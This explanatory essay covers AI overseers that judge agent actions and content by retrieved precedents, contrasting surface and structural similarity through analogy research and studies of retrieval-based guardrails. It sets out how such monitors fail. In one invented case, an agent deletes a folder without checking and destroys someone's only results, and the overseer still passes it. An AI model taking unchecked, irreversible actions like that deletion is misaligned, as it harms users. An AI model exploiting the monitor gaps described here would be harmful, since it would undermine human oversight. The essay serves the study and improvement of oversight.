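# Surface and structural similarity when AI overseers judge by past cases

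## What it means for an AI overseer to judge by past cases

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges the outputs or actions of another AI system, or content that people post, and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers build overseers because human review is slow and costly and human reviewers often disagree. In many overseers, the verdict comes from a judge model, a large language model (the kind of system behind modern chatbots) that reads the material. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic arrangement as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output or action under review, C is everything else the designer gives the judge model, and ŷ is the verdict. Developers use the verdicts to rank models, reward them during training and filter training data, so an overseer's mistakes can carry over into the next model.

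The designer chooses what C contains. It can be a list of written rules, a reference answer or a few worked examples, and some designers fill it with past cases. A precedent is a past case stored with its verdict, and sometimes with the reasons for that verdict. The case library is the stored collection of precedents. Exemplar-guided evaluation is judging a new case with the help of retrieved precedents, with or without written rules.

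The method depends heavily on the choice of precedents. Because of one fact about why something happened, two cases that look nearly identical can deserve opposite verdicts, and two that have almost no objects in common can deserve the same one. Whether an overseer can handle this depends a good deal on how it finds precedents and how it uses them.

### From a new case to a verdict

Suppose the overseer watches agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own through actions such as running commands and sending messages. A new case arrives as text, typically a record of what the user asked for and what the agent did. An embedding model converts that text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map with many dimensions. One small embedding model tested in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) produces 384 numbers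 for each text. Texts that an embedding model treats as alike lie close together.

Every precedent in the library already has an embedding of its own. The overseer compares the new embedding with each of these, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, so only their directions count. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine similarity is the common choice, but other measures exist. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system built at Meta that uses straight-line distance. The overseer keeps the few highest-scoring precedents.

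In some systems, the judge model then reads the retrieved precedents. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this for records of agents at work. To build the library, a language model tags every past record with its scenario, its type of risk and the way the agent behaved, and the system makes separate embeddings for the full text and for each tag. The system then groups similar records and keeps one typical record from each group, aiming for about a tenth of the total. For each record kept, the language model receives the correct verdict and writes a chain of reasoning that leads to it.

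When a new record comes in, AgentAuditor first retrieves the past cases whose full text has the highest cosine similarity to it. It then reranks these candidates by a weighted sum of their similarities to the new record on the three tags, and keeps the top few. It adds those cases and their written reasoning to the judge model's prompt, and the judge model uses them to decide the new case.

Other systems skip the reading and take a vote. The guardrail that Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, introduced works this way (kNN is short for "k nearest neighbours"). As Ronchetti sets out the calculation, each of the k closest precedents has a label yᵢ, equal to 1 for "reject" and 0 for "allow", and a distance dᵢ from the new case, equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity. The risk score is a weighted average of the labels:

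s = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ)

Dividing by distance gives closer precedents more weight. The standard settings use a bank of 100 examples, 50 of each label, and count the nearest 13. The full system runs this vote on a language model's internal activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes the text) at nine depths, runs it again on ordinary embeddings, and combines the results. No model re-examines a precedent to determine why it got its label.

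### Rules, trained classifiers and precedents

Overseers that judge by precedent differ from two older kinds. One of these judges by written rules and needs no past cases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model of this type, which takes a policy and a piece of content and reasons from the policy to a verdict on the content. To change the standard, a developer edits the policy.

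To train a classifier, developers collect thousands of examples, label them under a policy, and adjust the model until it reproduces the labels. The classifier is not given the policy itself, so it has to infer the boundary from what the examples on each side have in common. If the policy changes, the developers have to train it again. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, and that reasoning through a policy for every post takes time and computing power.

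Judging by precedents combines features of both. It uses labelled examples, as a classifier does, but keeps them outside the model, where a developer can add or remove them at will. Abdelfattah and colleagues report that moving kNNGuard to a new subject requires only a new bank of examples, which takes under ten seconds to build. However, a single example can affect a verdict more than it would in a classifier, which blends thousands of examples during training, so that one odd example usually matters little. An overseer that consults a handful of precedents can base its whole verdict on one of them, and if that one is a poor match, the verdict is probably wrong.

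In practice, designers mix the approaches. The guardrail in *SafeHarbor* (2026) retrieves the stored safety rules nearest to a request and the single closest harmless request, and a language model then decides whether the new request breaks the prohibition or falls under an exemption. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that decide refund, warranty and claim requests when given five or six numbered criteria and three past cases. The paper separates each precedent into its facts and its label, the decision on record. This distinction is useful because retrieval normally matches on the facts, while the overseer may copy the label. Rules can specify which facts matter to the judge model, but they don't guarantee that the search retrieves precedents that share those facts.

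### Surface and structure

So far, "similar" has covered at least two different things. The best-known way of separating them is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed to explain how people understand analogies. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) represents a situation as a set of objects and statements about them. A statement about one object is an attribute, such as LARGE(x). A statement that connects two or more things is a relation. First-order relations connect objects, as in COLLIDE(x, y). Higher-order relations connect other statements. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x and y collided and that this made y strike z. Causes, reasons and consequences are all expressed as higher-order relations.

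To understand "the atom is like the solar system", a person pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet, ignores attributes such as the sun's yellow color, and carries over the relations between the objects. Not every relation is included. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but the person carries over only the difference in mass, because mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a connected system with attraction and orbit. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems of relations the systematicity principle.

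A proper mapping also has to be consistent, and Gentner and Markman (1997) give two conditions for this in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*. One-to-one correspondence means that each element on one side matches at most one element on the other. Parallel connectivity means that when two relations match, the things they connect must match too. One of their examples is the proportion 1:3::3:9. The two 3s are identical, but pairing them would be a mistake because one is the larger term of its ratio and the other is the smaller. The right pairing is 1 with 3 and 3 with 9.

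Once a person has matched the structure of an old situation to that of a new one, they can project further facts from the old to the new. Gentner and Markman stress that these projections are guesses that need to be checked separately. Reusing a precedent's verdict is one such guess, and it is reasonable to the extent that the facts behind the old verdict have counterparts in the new case.

Once attributes are separated from relations, we can say what two cases share. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) uses sets of specially written short stories to test what reminds people of a story they have read before. In the best-known set, a hawk named Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. The hunter shoots at her and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and offers him some, and the grateful hunter pledges never to shoot at a hawk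 again. Four further stories each match this one in a different way.

| Kind of match | Similar objects | Same first-order relations | Same higher-order relations | The matching story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | yes | yes | yes | A sportsman's featherless bolts miss an eagle. She gives him tailfeathers, and he promises never to attack eagles again. |
| Analogy | no | yes | yes | A country's badly aimed missiles miss its neighbour, which makes fine computers. The neighbour offers to sell it some, and it promises never to attack again. |
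| Surface match | yes | yes | no | An eagle gives a sportsman tailfeathers so that he will promise not to attack. He later shoots her down with a bolt that carries her own feathers. |
| First-order match only | no | yes | no | A country sells its neighbour a supercomputer in return for a promise of peace. The neighbour later overwhelms it with missiles that such computers guide. |

The surface match contains nearly everything in Karla's story: a bird of prey, a man with a weapon, an attack, a gift of feathers and a promise. But what causes what is different. Karla's gift follows a failed attack and wins her safety, whereas the eagle's gift comes first and arms the man who kills her. Someone who relied only on Karla's story would advise the eagle to give the man her feathers, and he would shoot her.

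Surface similarity is likeness in objects, characters, setting, topic or wording, and structural similarity is likeness in how the parts are related, above all in causes, reasons and consequences. Both come in degrees, and *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) treats them as two axes along which any pair of situations can vary. In everyday life the two often go together, as Gentner (2025) points out in *Analogy*, so situations that look alike will often be usefully similar in structure too. The difficulty for an overseer is in cases that are similar in one way but not the other.

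Petersen and colleagues also describe retrieval, searching memory for a candidate, as a separate process from mapping, lining the candidate up with the present situation. In an overseer that reads its precedents, the embedding search similarly does the retrieval, and the judge model does any careful mapping.

### The deleted folder: an invented example

The following three invented cases use the kind of material an overseer of agents might handle. In each, surface similarity and structural similarity conflict.

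- **New case.** Asked to free disk space, the agent deleted the cache folder without checking it; the folder held the only copy of some results. (The right verdict is "unacceptable".)
- **Precedent S.** Asked to free disk space, the agent deleted the cache folder after confirming that it could be rebuilt. (Verdict on record: acceptable.)
- **Precedent R.** Asked to tidy a mailing list, the agent deleted contacts without checking that a copy existed. (Verdict on record: unacceptable.)

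S looks closer to the new case than R does. The task and the folder are the same, and the agent could have run exactly the same command. A crude word count also favors S. Without filler words such as "the", "to" and "that", the new case contains 14 different words and each precedent contains 11. The new case shares eight words with S (asked, free, disk, space, agent, deleted, cache, folder) and six with R (asked, agent, deleted, without, checking, copy). If each text is represented as a list of ones and zeros marking which words occur in it, the cosine similarity to the new case is 8/√(14 × 11), or 0.64, for S and 0.48 for R. An embedding model compares texts in a much subtler way and might in principle rank R above S, but it would take an experiment to find out whether such models do so in practice.

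R is closer to the new case in structure. The folder corresponds to the contacts, and freeing space corresponds to tidying the list. The verdict in R was based on the agent destroying something without first finding out whether anyone could get it back, and that reason also applies to the new case. It doesn't apply to S, where the agent did find out. Nothing in R establishes that the contacts were the only copy, so the harm in the new case may well be worse, but the verdict in R does not depend on whether they were.

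With word-count similarities standing in for real ones, kNNGuard's voting formula gives a risk score of about 0.41 based on the two precedents. This is below the 0.5 threshold between "allow" and "reject", so the overseer passes an agent that has just destroyed someone's results.

*AgentTrust* (2026), which describes an overseer for agents' actions, raises the same problem for an even simpler design that stores the verdict for each action and reuses it when the action recurs. A harmless action and a malicious one can be identical on the surface, so looking actions up by their surface will return the wrong precedent for one of them. The AgentTrust system instead retrieves past cases by meaning and passes them to a judge model, which still assesses the new action's specific intent.

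With that last step, a judge model can get the right verdict from S alone. Gentner notes that when people line up two situations, they tend to notice differences between things that play the same role in both. S and the new case line up almost word for word, except that one agent checked and the other did not. Comparing them can therefore show why the old verdict does not carry over. A vote cannot get the right verdict from S alone, because it counts S towards "acceptable" however obvious the difference is.

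## The view that similar cases are a sound guide

The deleted folder is a deliberately awkward example. Most pairs of cases that look alike probably deserve the same verdict, and an overseer that follows its nearest precedents could still make fewer mistakes than one that works from written rules. Much of the argument for this comes from the law and from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s. Since 2023, researchers have also tested the idea on content moderation, with some large gains.

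### Similar problems, similar solutions

In case-based reasoning, a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution, with changes where necessary. *CBR in Context* (1996), the introduction to a book on the field, gives two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the world is regular, so similar problems have similar solutions. The second is that the same types of problem tend to recur, so a solution is usually worth keeping. Both assumptions are plausible for overseers. Spammers send the same message thousands of times with small changes, and users give agents the same few kinds of task every day.

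Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described the process as a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal after trying it out or asking a teacher to evaluate it.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

In one of their examples, a new patient reminds a physician of another patient from two weeks earlier. If the resemblance lies in important symptoms rather than hair color, the physician can reuse the earlier diagnosis and treatment.

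Three of the four steps are easy for an overseer. Revising is harder, because a verdict of "unsafe" usually doesn't visibly work or fail the way a treatment does. Someone, such as a human moderator who hears an appeal, has to check the verdict, and the corrected case can then go into the library.

*CBR in Context* gives several reasons to rely on past cases rather than written rules. Experts often struggle to state the rules they follow, but readily tell "war stories" about cases they have seen. Where people understand a field poorly, their rules will be imperfect, while a past case at least records what happened in one set of circumstances. Users can often add a missing case without an engineer's help. Someone who doubts a result can also look at the precedent and decide whether it is comparable.

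Aamodt and Plaza trace another reason to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that everyday concepts such as "bird" and "chair" can't be usefully defined by necessary and sufficient features. A program can instead represent such a concept by its instances. "Harassment" and "recklessness" are plausibly concepts of this kind, which would explain why moderators can agree on many examples but not on a definition.

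### Treating like cases alike

Another argument for relying on similar cases is fairness. If an overseer removes one person's post and leaves up another that is the same in every way that matters, the first person has reason to complain, even if either decision would have been defensible on its own.

The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor thinks this argument applies less widely than people suppose. In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (2004), he points out that when the same reasons settle both cases, a judge who follows those reasons will reach the same result anyway. The principle of treating like cases alike makes a difference only when the reasons leave a choice open. Suppose any sentence between 8 and 12 years would be proportionate for an armed robbery. A court gives one robber 10 years, then gives 12 to a second robber whose case is identical in all relevant respects. Nothing is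 wrong with 12 years as such, but the second robber could reasonably object to getting more than the first.

Marmor gives two reasons for matching the earlier sentence. Visibly equal treatment gives people less cause to suspect prejudice, and predictable decisions let them plan. He considers the first reason fairly weak, since a prejudiced judge can almost always find some difference between two cases, and published reasons and appeals may protect people better. The value of predictability depends on the area of law. People should be able to work out their taxes in advance, but there is little benefit in letting a would-be robber calculate the exact penalty. Something similar probably holds for AI overseers, because predictable verdicts help both honest users and anyone looking for a gap to exploit.

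An overseer that follows a bad precedent is consistent, but it repeats the mistake. Courts that rely on precedent have a way to limit the damage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains, a later court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. The court may not rely on a fact that was present in the earlier case, because that would imply that the earlier court got it wrong.

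### Collections of judged cases

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the University of Washington propose using precedents to align AI systems with human values. Developers often try to do this with broad principles, for example that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, or with a longer list known as a constitution. In *Case Repositories*, the group argues that such principles don't settle what a system should do when values conflict or when two communities want different things. They note that medicine, business and law all train people on case studies for this reason. They suggest building a shared collection of judged cases to complement a constitution.

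A case here is a question someone might ask an AI system, together with judgments about which kinds of answer would be appropriate. For a trial on legal advice, the researchers gathered 33 "seed" questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that has millions of American users, sells user data and runs ads asks what the company's legal strategy should include.

The researchers then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. They showed the experts the questions and five types of answer, ranging from a refusal to specific advice that cites particular laws. The experts discussed which facts made an answer appropriate. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operates, whether minors play, what data it and its advertisers collect, and how its terms of service are worded.

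The language model GPT-4 then rewrote the seed questions, changing one of these dimensions at a time. It produced three versions of the game company's question, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of answer would be, and can edit questions that make no sense.

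This is a careful way to build a library, because experts identify the facts that matter before anyone gives a verdict. It also makes retrieval harder. The three versions of the game company's question are nearly identical but differ in one fact a lawyer would care about, and a search that treated them as interchangeable would waste the experts' work. Feng and colleagues describe the process but do not test whether a model gives better answers with such a collection.

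### Precedents against written rules

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023), two members of the same group, compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written guidelines, for both people and a language model. They expected guidelines to fall short because the wording is imprecise, readers interpret it differently, and many of an online community's norms aren't written down.

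One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the right answer was what the community's moderators had done. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating from one of two groups, either people who had seen toxic posts but never been a target or people who had also been a target. The researchers recruited 35 Reddit users for the first task and 60 paid participants for the second.

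In the precedent condition, an embedding search found the 15 past cases closest to the new one. The participant, or the language model (a version of GPT-4), marked each as a precedent or not applicable. The verdict was the most common decision among the chosen precedents or, in a tie, the decision of the closest case. In the other condition, participants and the model read the guidelines and decided for themselves.

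The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when precedents replaced guidelines.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Games (Reddit) | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Coronavirus (Reddit) | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| AmItheAsshole (Reddit) | +3.3, not significant | +10.6, not significant |
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |

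These are big improvements, although the human results for Reddit come from few comments: 10 for Coronavirus, 20 for Games and 30 for AmItheAsshole. Part of the language model's gain from precedents may also come from extra computation or from the voting, because the model received the 15 past cases in 15 separate prompts but the guidelines in one. On AmItheAsshole, people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators are lenient about ambiguous comments, which leaves less for precedents to clarify.

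The experiment also tested whether people need to follow precedents or only see them. After choosing precedents, each participant gave a personal verdict that didn't have to agree with them. These free verdicts did not significantly beat the guidelines in the four groups where the vote had. The pattern was reversed in AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts beat the guidelines by 20 points. The samples were small, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. Still, the benefit in most groups seems to have come from deferring to past decisions, and this is about the best evidence there is for judging by resemblance. It makes sense if moderators have habits that outsiders don't share and that no guideline mentions.

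For the same reason, the accuracy figures measure agreement with a community's past behavior. If its moderators were unfair, a more accurate overseer would be unfair in the same way.

Chen and Zhang also calculated how accurate the judgments would have been with fewer retrieved cases. Accuracy usually levelled off, but at different points: at three cases for one of the toxicity groups, at five for Coronavirus, and not before ten for Games. With only one or three cases, it was erratic. They suspect that the nearest few cases are sometimes similar to the new one but not very relevant to it, which is a problem for any overseer that relies on a single closest match.

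### Moderation with an editable library

Class-RAG, Meta's 2024 moderation system, was an early attempt to use precedents in an automatic filter. Chen and colleagues gave it separate collections of safe and unsafe prompts. For each new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest examples from each collection and gives them to the judge model, along with a short explanation of each label. The judge is Llama-3-8b, a small language model that the team trained to use such examples. To save time, it outputs a single word, and the system uses the probability of "unsafe" as the score.

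The main attraction was "semantic hotfixing", as the team calls it. In software, a hotfix is a quick repair to a program already in use. When a new kind of harmful prompt appears, a developer can add a few labelled examples to the library, and the system starts to catch prompts with a similar meaning. According to the team, this takes minutes to hours, while retraining a classifier takes days to weeks.

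The team tested this with two sets of image-generation prompts from outside the training data. The score they used reaches 1 when a system ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. They averaged it over ordinary prompts and versions disguised with changes such as typos and extra spaces. On the harder set, I2P++, Class-RAG scored 0.235 with its original library of about 7,000 examples. Adding 212 examples from the two new sets raised the score to 0.501, and adding 1,691 raised it to 0.677. On the other set, the score rose from 0.914 to 0.974. It probably started high because those prompts resembled the training data.

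So a few hundred relevant examples helped more than thousands of unrelated ones. However, the unsafe half of I2P++ consists of prompts for image generators, while the safe half consists of captions from a photograph collection. The halves probably differ in style as well as safety, so a system could do well by detecting which source a new prompt resembles.

Another test measured how closely the judge model follows its precedents. The team swapped every label in the library and removed the explanations. Class-RAG then changed its verdict on 99.5% of the safe prompts but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones, a difference the team attributes to Llama's earlier safety training. This suggests that a hotfix is good at blocking something new but much less reliable at unblocking something the system wrongly rejects.

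### Precedents with reasons attached

A later guardrail for images uses more detailed precedents. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, store each image with a caption, a label, the policy in question and a rationale for the verdict. A model that can interpret images writes the caption, predicts the label and explains its prediction. If the prediction matches the human label, the case goes into the library. Otherwise the model criticizes its caption, looks for details it missed, and tries again. This second attempt raised the share of labelled images that became precedents from 75% to 90%.

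The researchers tested the guardrail on 11 policies, including hate, violence and spam, with just 16 labelled images for each. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that really broke a policy with the share of violations caught. GPT-4o scored 0.584 with the definitions of all 11 policies in its prompt and 0.726 with retrieved precedents instead. Precedents also helped with new policies. After training on ten policies, a guardrail that used precedents scored 0.659 on the eleventh, while one trained on fixed policies scored 0.492. The guardrail that used precedents scored higher mostly because it missed fewer violations.

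The team removed parts of the precedents one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the policy text lowered the score by 2.0 points (hundredths of F1), and removing the rationale lowered it by 1.6. Together they added 17 points to the baseline, so either one alone provides most of the benefit. The choice of precedent mattered more. The gain rose from 11.2 points to 17.0 when the system ignored precedents below a set level of similarity instead of always using the closest. In a separate comparison, the open model LLaVA scored 55.2 out of 100 with policy definitions alone, 61.3 with retrieved precedents, and 33.6 with definitions plus randomly chosen examples, so irrelevant precedents were much worse than none.

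That last result strongly supports retrieving by similarity, but much of the benefit seems to have come from finding the right policy. When the researchers told GPT-4o which policy to check, the advantage of precedents over definitions shrank from 14.2 points to 5.9, and for LLaVA it shrank from 6.1 to 1.5. Matching the topic is enough to find the right policy, because an image of pills will lead to other images of pills, and so to the policy on drugs. Deciding whether a particular image of pills breaks that policy is a different problem.

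### Storing a model's own answers

In all these systems, people supplied the original labels. A model could also build a library from its own experience, which would complete the cycle that Aamodt and Plaza described. Yin and Leake presented a simple version in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse* (August 2026). Their program stores each question with the model's answer and a note of whether the answer was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model adds an explanation of its mistake. When a new question arrives, the program retrieves the case with the most similar question and adds it to the prompt.

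Yin and Leake tried this with six language models on multiple-choice exam questions in history, science and mathematics. Accuracy rose in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, stayed the same in two and fell in two, though only four of the differences were statistically significant. The largest gain was for phi-4 in mathematics, from 78.8% to 90.9%. In one variant, the model gets a second try after a wrong answer, and the program stores only the cases that end in success. Here GPT-4.1 nano correctly answered 23 history questions that it had previously got wrong, but its total rose by only 11, so it must also have missed about 12 that it had previously got right. Yin and Leake think a retrieved case may sometimes mislead the model.

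Answering exam questions differs from overseeing an AI system, and every stored answer in this study came with reliable feedback. Yin and Leake also expect stored cases to make a model more consistent even without feedback, but they have not tested this. For an overseer, that consistency would have both benefits and risks. An overseer that stored an unchecked mistake could use it as a precedent for the next similar case, then store that result too.

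### What the measure of similarity must capture

The view assumes that the cases a search ranks as closest also tend to share the facts that make a verdict right, as its supporters have usually said. *CBR in Context* says that similar problems will have similar solutions only given "the right way of describing" the problems. The physician needs to match symptoms, and Marmor's two robberies are alike in all relevant respects.

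Older case-based programs often had explicit help in judging which similarities matter. *CBR in Context* describes a step called situation assessment, in which the reasoner works out which features of the new case are relevant before searching for past cases. Aamodt and Plaza contrast programs that retrieve cases by superficial features with programs that use general knowledge of a field to explain why two cases match. The second approach takes more work and isn't possible where nobody can supply that knowledge.

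An overseer that embeds the whole text of a case skips this step, so the embedding model in effect determines what counts as relevant. Chen and Zhang defend embedding distance as "a reasonable proxy" for relevance, arguing that the text of a comment or request contains all the facts of the case. But a fact can be in the text and have almost no effect on the distance. Their prompt for the language model did little to correct for this, since it defined a relevant precedent as one that shares "some similarities" with the new comment.

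How much this matters depends on the material. If most posts about online casinos are spam, a search that matches by topic will usually return the right verdict. In the example of the deleted folder, matching by topic leads to the wrong verdict.

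## The view that memory finds cases by their surface

Psychologists have long studied how people find useful past cases. Their best-known conclusion is that surface similarity most affects which cases people recall, while structural similarity most affects whether they find the comparison convincing. If so, a person can fail to recall the best case they know, yet see its value as soon as someone else mentions it.

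### The radiation problem

Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions so that their effects add up there.

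In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave students a military story with much the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but the ruler has planted mines that go off under any large force. So the general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and reach the fortress together. The fortress corresponds to the tumor and the army to the rays, but the story contains no doctor, patient or rays.

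Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, give the typical results. About 10% of students solve the radiation problem unaided, about 30% solve it after reading the fortress story, and about 75% solve it when the experimenter also tells them the story may help. Since 10% would have succeeded anyway, perhaps only 20% thought of the story by themselves and used it.

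The students who missed the connection remembered the story but did not think to use it. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 27 students memorized the fortress story and two unrelated stories for what looked like a separate recall task. They wrote out each story from memory, took a short break and then tried the radiation problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, only three (20%) found it, and two of those solutions were incomplete. The two groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Twelve of the 15 students who got no hint said it had not occurred to them to use the stories.

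Simplifying the task helped only somewhat. Gick and Holyoak dropped the two irrelevant stories and had some students start the radiation problem before they read about the fortress. Of the 37 students who read the story, 43% found the solution before any hint, and 76% had found it by the end. Starting on the problem first made no clear difference. About a third of the students used the story only after someone suggested it, even though they had just read it and written it out.

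Novick and Holyoak (1991) note that researchers have often compared people with and without such a hint. Bauernschmidt later repeated the original comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint significantly improved performance.

However, besides indicating that a past case is relevant, the hint narrows the search to three stories, which students can try one by one. Gick and Holyoak point out that trying every case would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything in memory might turn out to be useful. Similarly, an overseer's designer can put all the precedents in the judge model's prompt if there are only three, but needs some way to search them if there are thousands.

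Once students knew to use the story, its structure made a large difference. In another experiment, every student who read a story also got the hint, but some read a version in which the general splits the army to stage a parade that the whole country can see. The troops make the same movements in both versions, but for different reasons. Of the students who read the attack story, 76% found the solution, compared with 49% of those who read the parade story and 8% of those who read no story.

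### When the wrong case comes to mind

People can miss a useful case, and they can also be misled by a wrong one. The psychologist Brian Ross showed this second risk in a 1984 experiment that Gentner and colleagues describe. Ross taught people six principles of probability, each with a different story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Each test problem's story line resembled the one taught with the right principle, the one taught with a wrong principle, or none of them. People did better when the story line matched the right principle than when it was unfamiliar, and worse when it matched a wrong one.

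As in the example of the deleted folder, a familiar surface helps only when it happens to go with the right answer. In later work (1989), Ross studied thinking of an earlier problem separately from applying it. Similar story lines strongly influenced whether people thought of the earlier problem, but had little influence on whether they then applied it correctly.

A misleading reminder can also change how people understand the new case. In *Encoding effects of remindings*, Ross and Bradshaw had people read ambiguous stories containing a superficial cue to an earlier story. The earlier story affected how they interpreted the new one, and reading times suggested that this happened while they were first making sense of it. If so, carefully comparing the two cases afterwards may not be enough, because the old case has already influenced how people understand the new one.

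Even a good precedent can reduce the number of other solutions people suggest. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment with the attack and the parade, students who read about the attack suggested an average of 1.17 other solutions to the radiation problem, while students who read no story suggested 2.12. People can also carry over a bad idea. In a further experiment, students had to work out for themselves how to capture the fortress, and 24 of them proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of these students then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. That cannot work, because the rays would still affect the tumor and the healthy tissue equally. But the researchers had asked for every idea, so the students may not have thought this one would work.

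### Changing surface and structure separately

The fortress story has almost no surface resemblance to the radiation problem, so it cannot show how much such a resemblance would have helped. Holyoak and Koh tested this with a story about an expensive lightbulb in a physics laboratory. The bulb is sealed, and its filament has broken. A strong laser could fuse the filament but would shatter the glass, so the staff aim several weak lasers at the filament from different directions.

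In one experiment, some students had learned about the radiation problem from their psychology textbook three to seven days before they tried to solve the lightbulb problem in the laboratory. Of these students, 81% solved it without a hint, compared with 10% of students whose textbook did not cover the radiation problem. Lasers are much more like X-rays than an army is, and this similarity seems to have helped. People can evidently retrieve a case from a different field after several days, at least when it contains something that looks familiar.

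In their other experiment, Holyoak and Koh used the lightbulb story as the past case and the radiation problem as the new one. They changed the surface by replacing the lasers with ultrasound. To change the structure, they removed the danger to the glass and made each machine too weak to work alone. The staff still used several machines from different directions, but the directions no longer mattered much, since nothing around the filament needed protection. Fifteen or 16 students read each version.

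| Version of the story | Solved before the hint | Solved in all |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing the surface and changing the structure hurt performance about equally. Once students had the hint, the surface no longer made a significant difference, but the structure still did. These results support the idea that surface matters mainly for retrieval. They also suggest that structure matters for retrieval, which is a weaker conclusion than that memory works by surface alone.

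Holyoak and Koh explain the results with a simple account of memory. Each feature that a person attends to in the new problem activates the past cases that share it. The activations add up, and a case comes to mind if its total passes some threshold. This account gives surface features no special role. The fortress story is hard to retrieve because it shares few noticeable features with the radiation problem, and people who don't yet understand a problem may not know which of its features are causally important.

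However, the experiment has a weakness as a test of retrieval. To solve the problem before the hint, students had to recall the lightbulb story and apply it, so some of the effect of structure may have come from applying it. Gentner and colleagues raise this objection to problem-solving studies in general, because people may think of a past case, decide it is no use and never mention it. Their own experiments therefore gave people no problem to solve.

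### Reminding without a problem to solve

The story of Karla the hawk and the stories that match it come from these experiments. In Experiment 1, 30 MIT students read 32 stories, of which 18 were originals like Karla's and 14 were fillers. About a week later, each student read 18 new stories, one for each original. Six were surface matches, six were analogies, and six were first-order matches, which share the original's individual events but not its characters or causal structure.

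The students wrote down any earlier story that a new one brought to mind, in as much detail as they could. Two judges scored the answers without knowing which type of match had prompted them. The researchers had also avoided repeating words where they could, changing "hawk" to "eagle" and "arrows" to "bolts", so the students could not rely on recognizing the same words.

Students recalled 78% of the original stories when given surface matches, 44% when given analogies and 25% when given first-order matches. The same students then rated each pair's soundness, meaning how well someone could draw conclusions about one story from the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. The analogies averaged 4.40, the surface matches 2.80 and the first-order matches 2.74. Adding similar characters and objects to a first-order match roughly tripled recall but left soundness almost unchanged. Adding a shared causal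 structure improved recall by much less but raised soundness by 1.66 points.

Gentner and colleagues saw several ways this result could be misleading. The surface matches might have been more similar to the originals overall. The instructions for rating soundness had described bad matches as "superficial", which might have turned students against surface similarity. The ratings also came from people who had just done the memory task.

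Experiment 2 dealt with all three problems. Thirty-six students did the memory task. A separate group of 20 rated soundness, under instructions that didn't warn them about superficial resemblance, and another group of 20 rated similarity, which they could interpret as they liked. The researchers also added a literal similarity condition, which completed a two-by-two design of objects and causal structure.

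| Type of match | Similar objects | Same causal structure | Originals recalled | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | yes | yes | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Surface match | yes | no | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Analogy | no | yes | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| First-order match only | no | no | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

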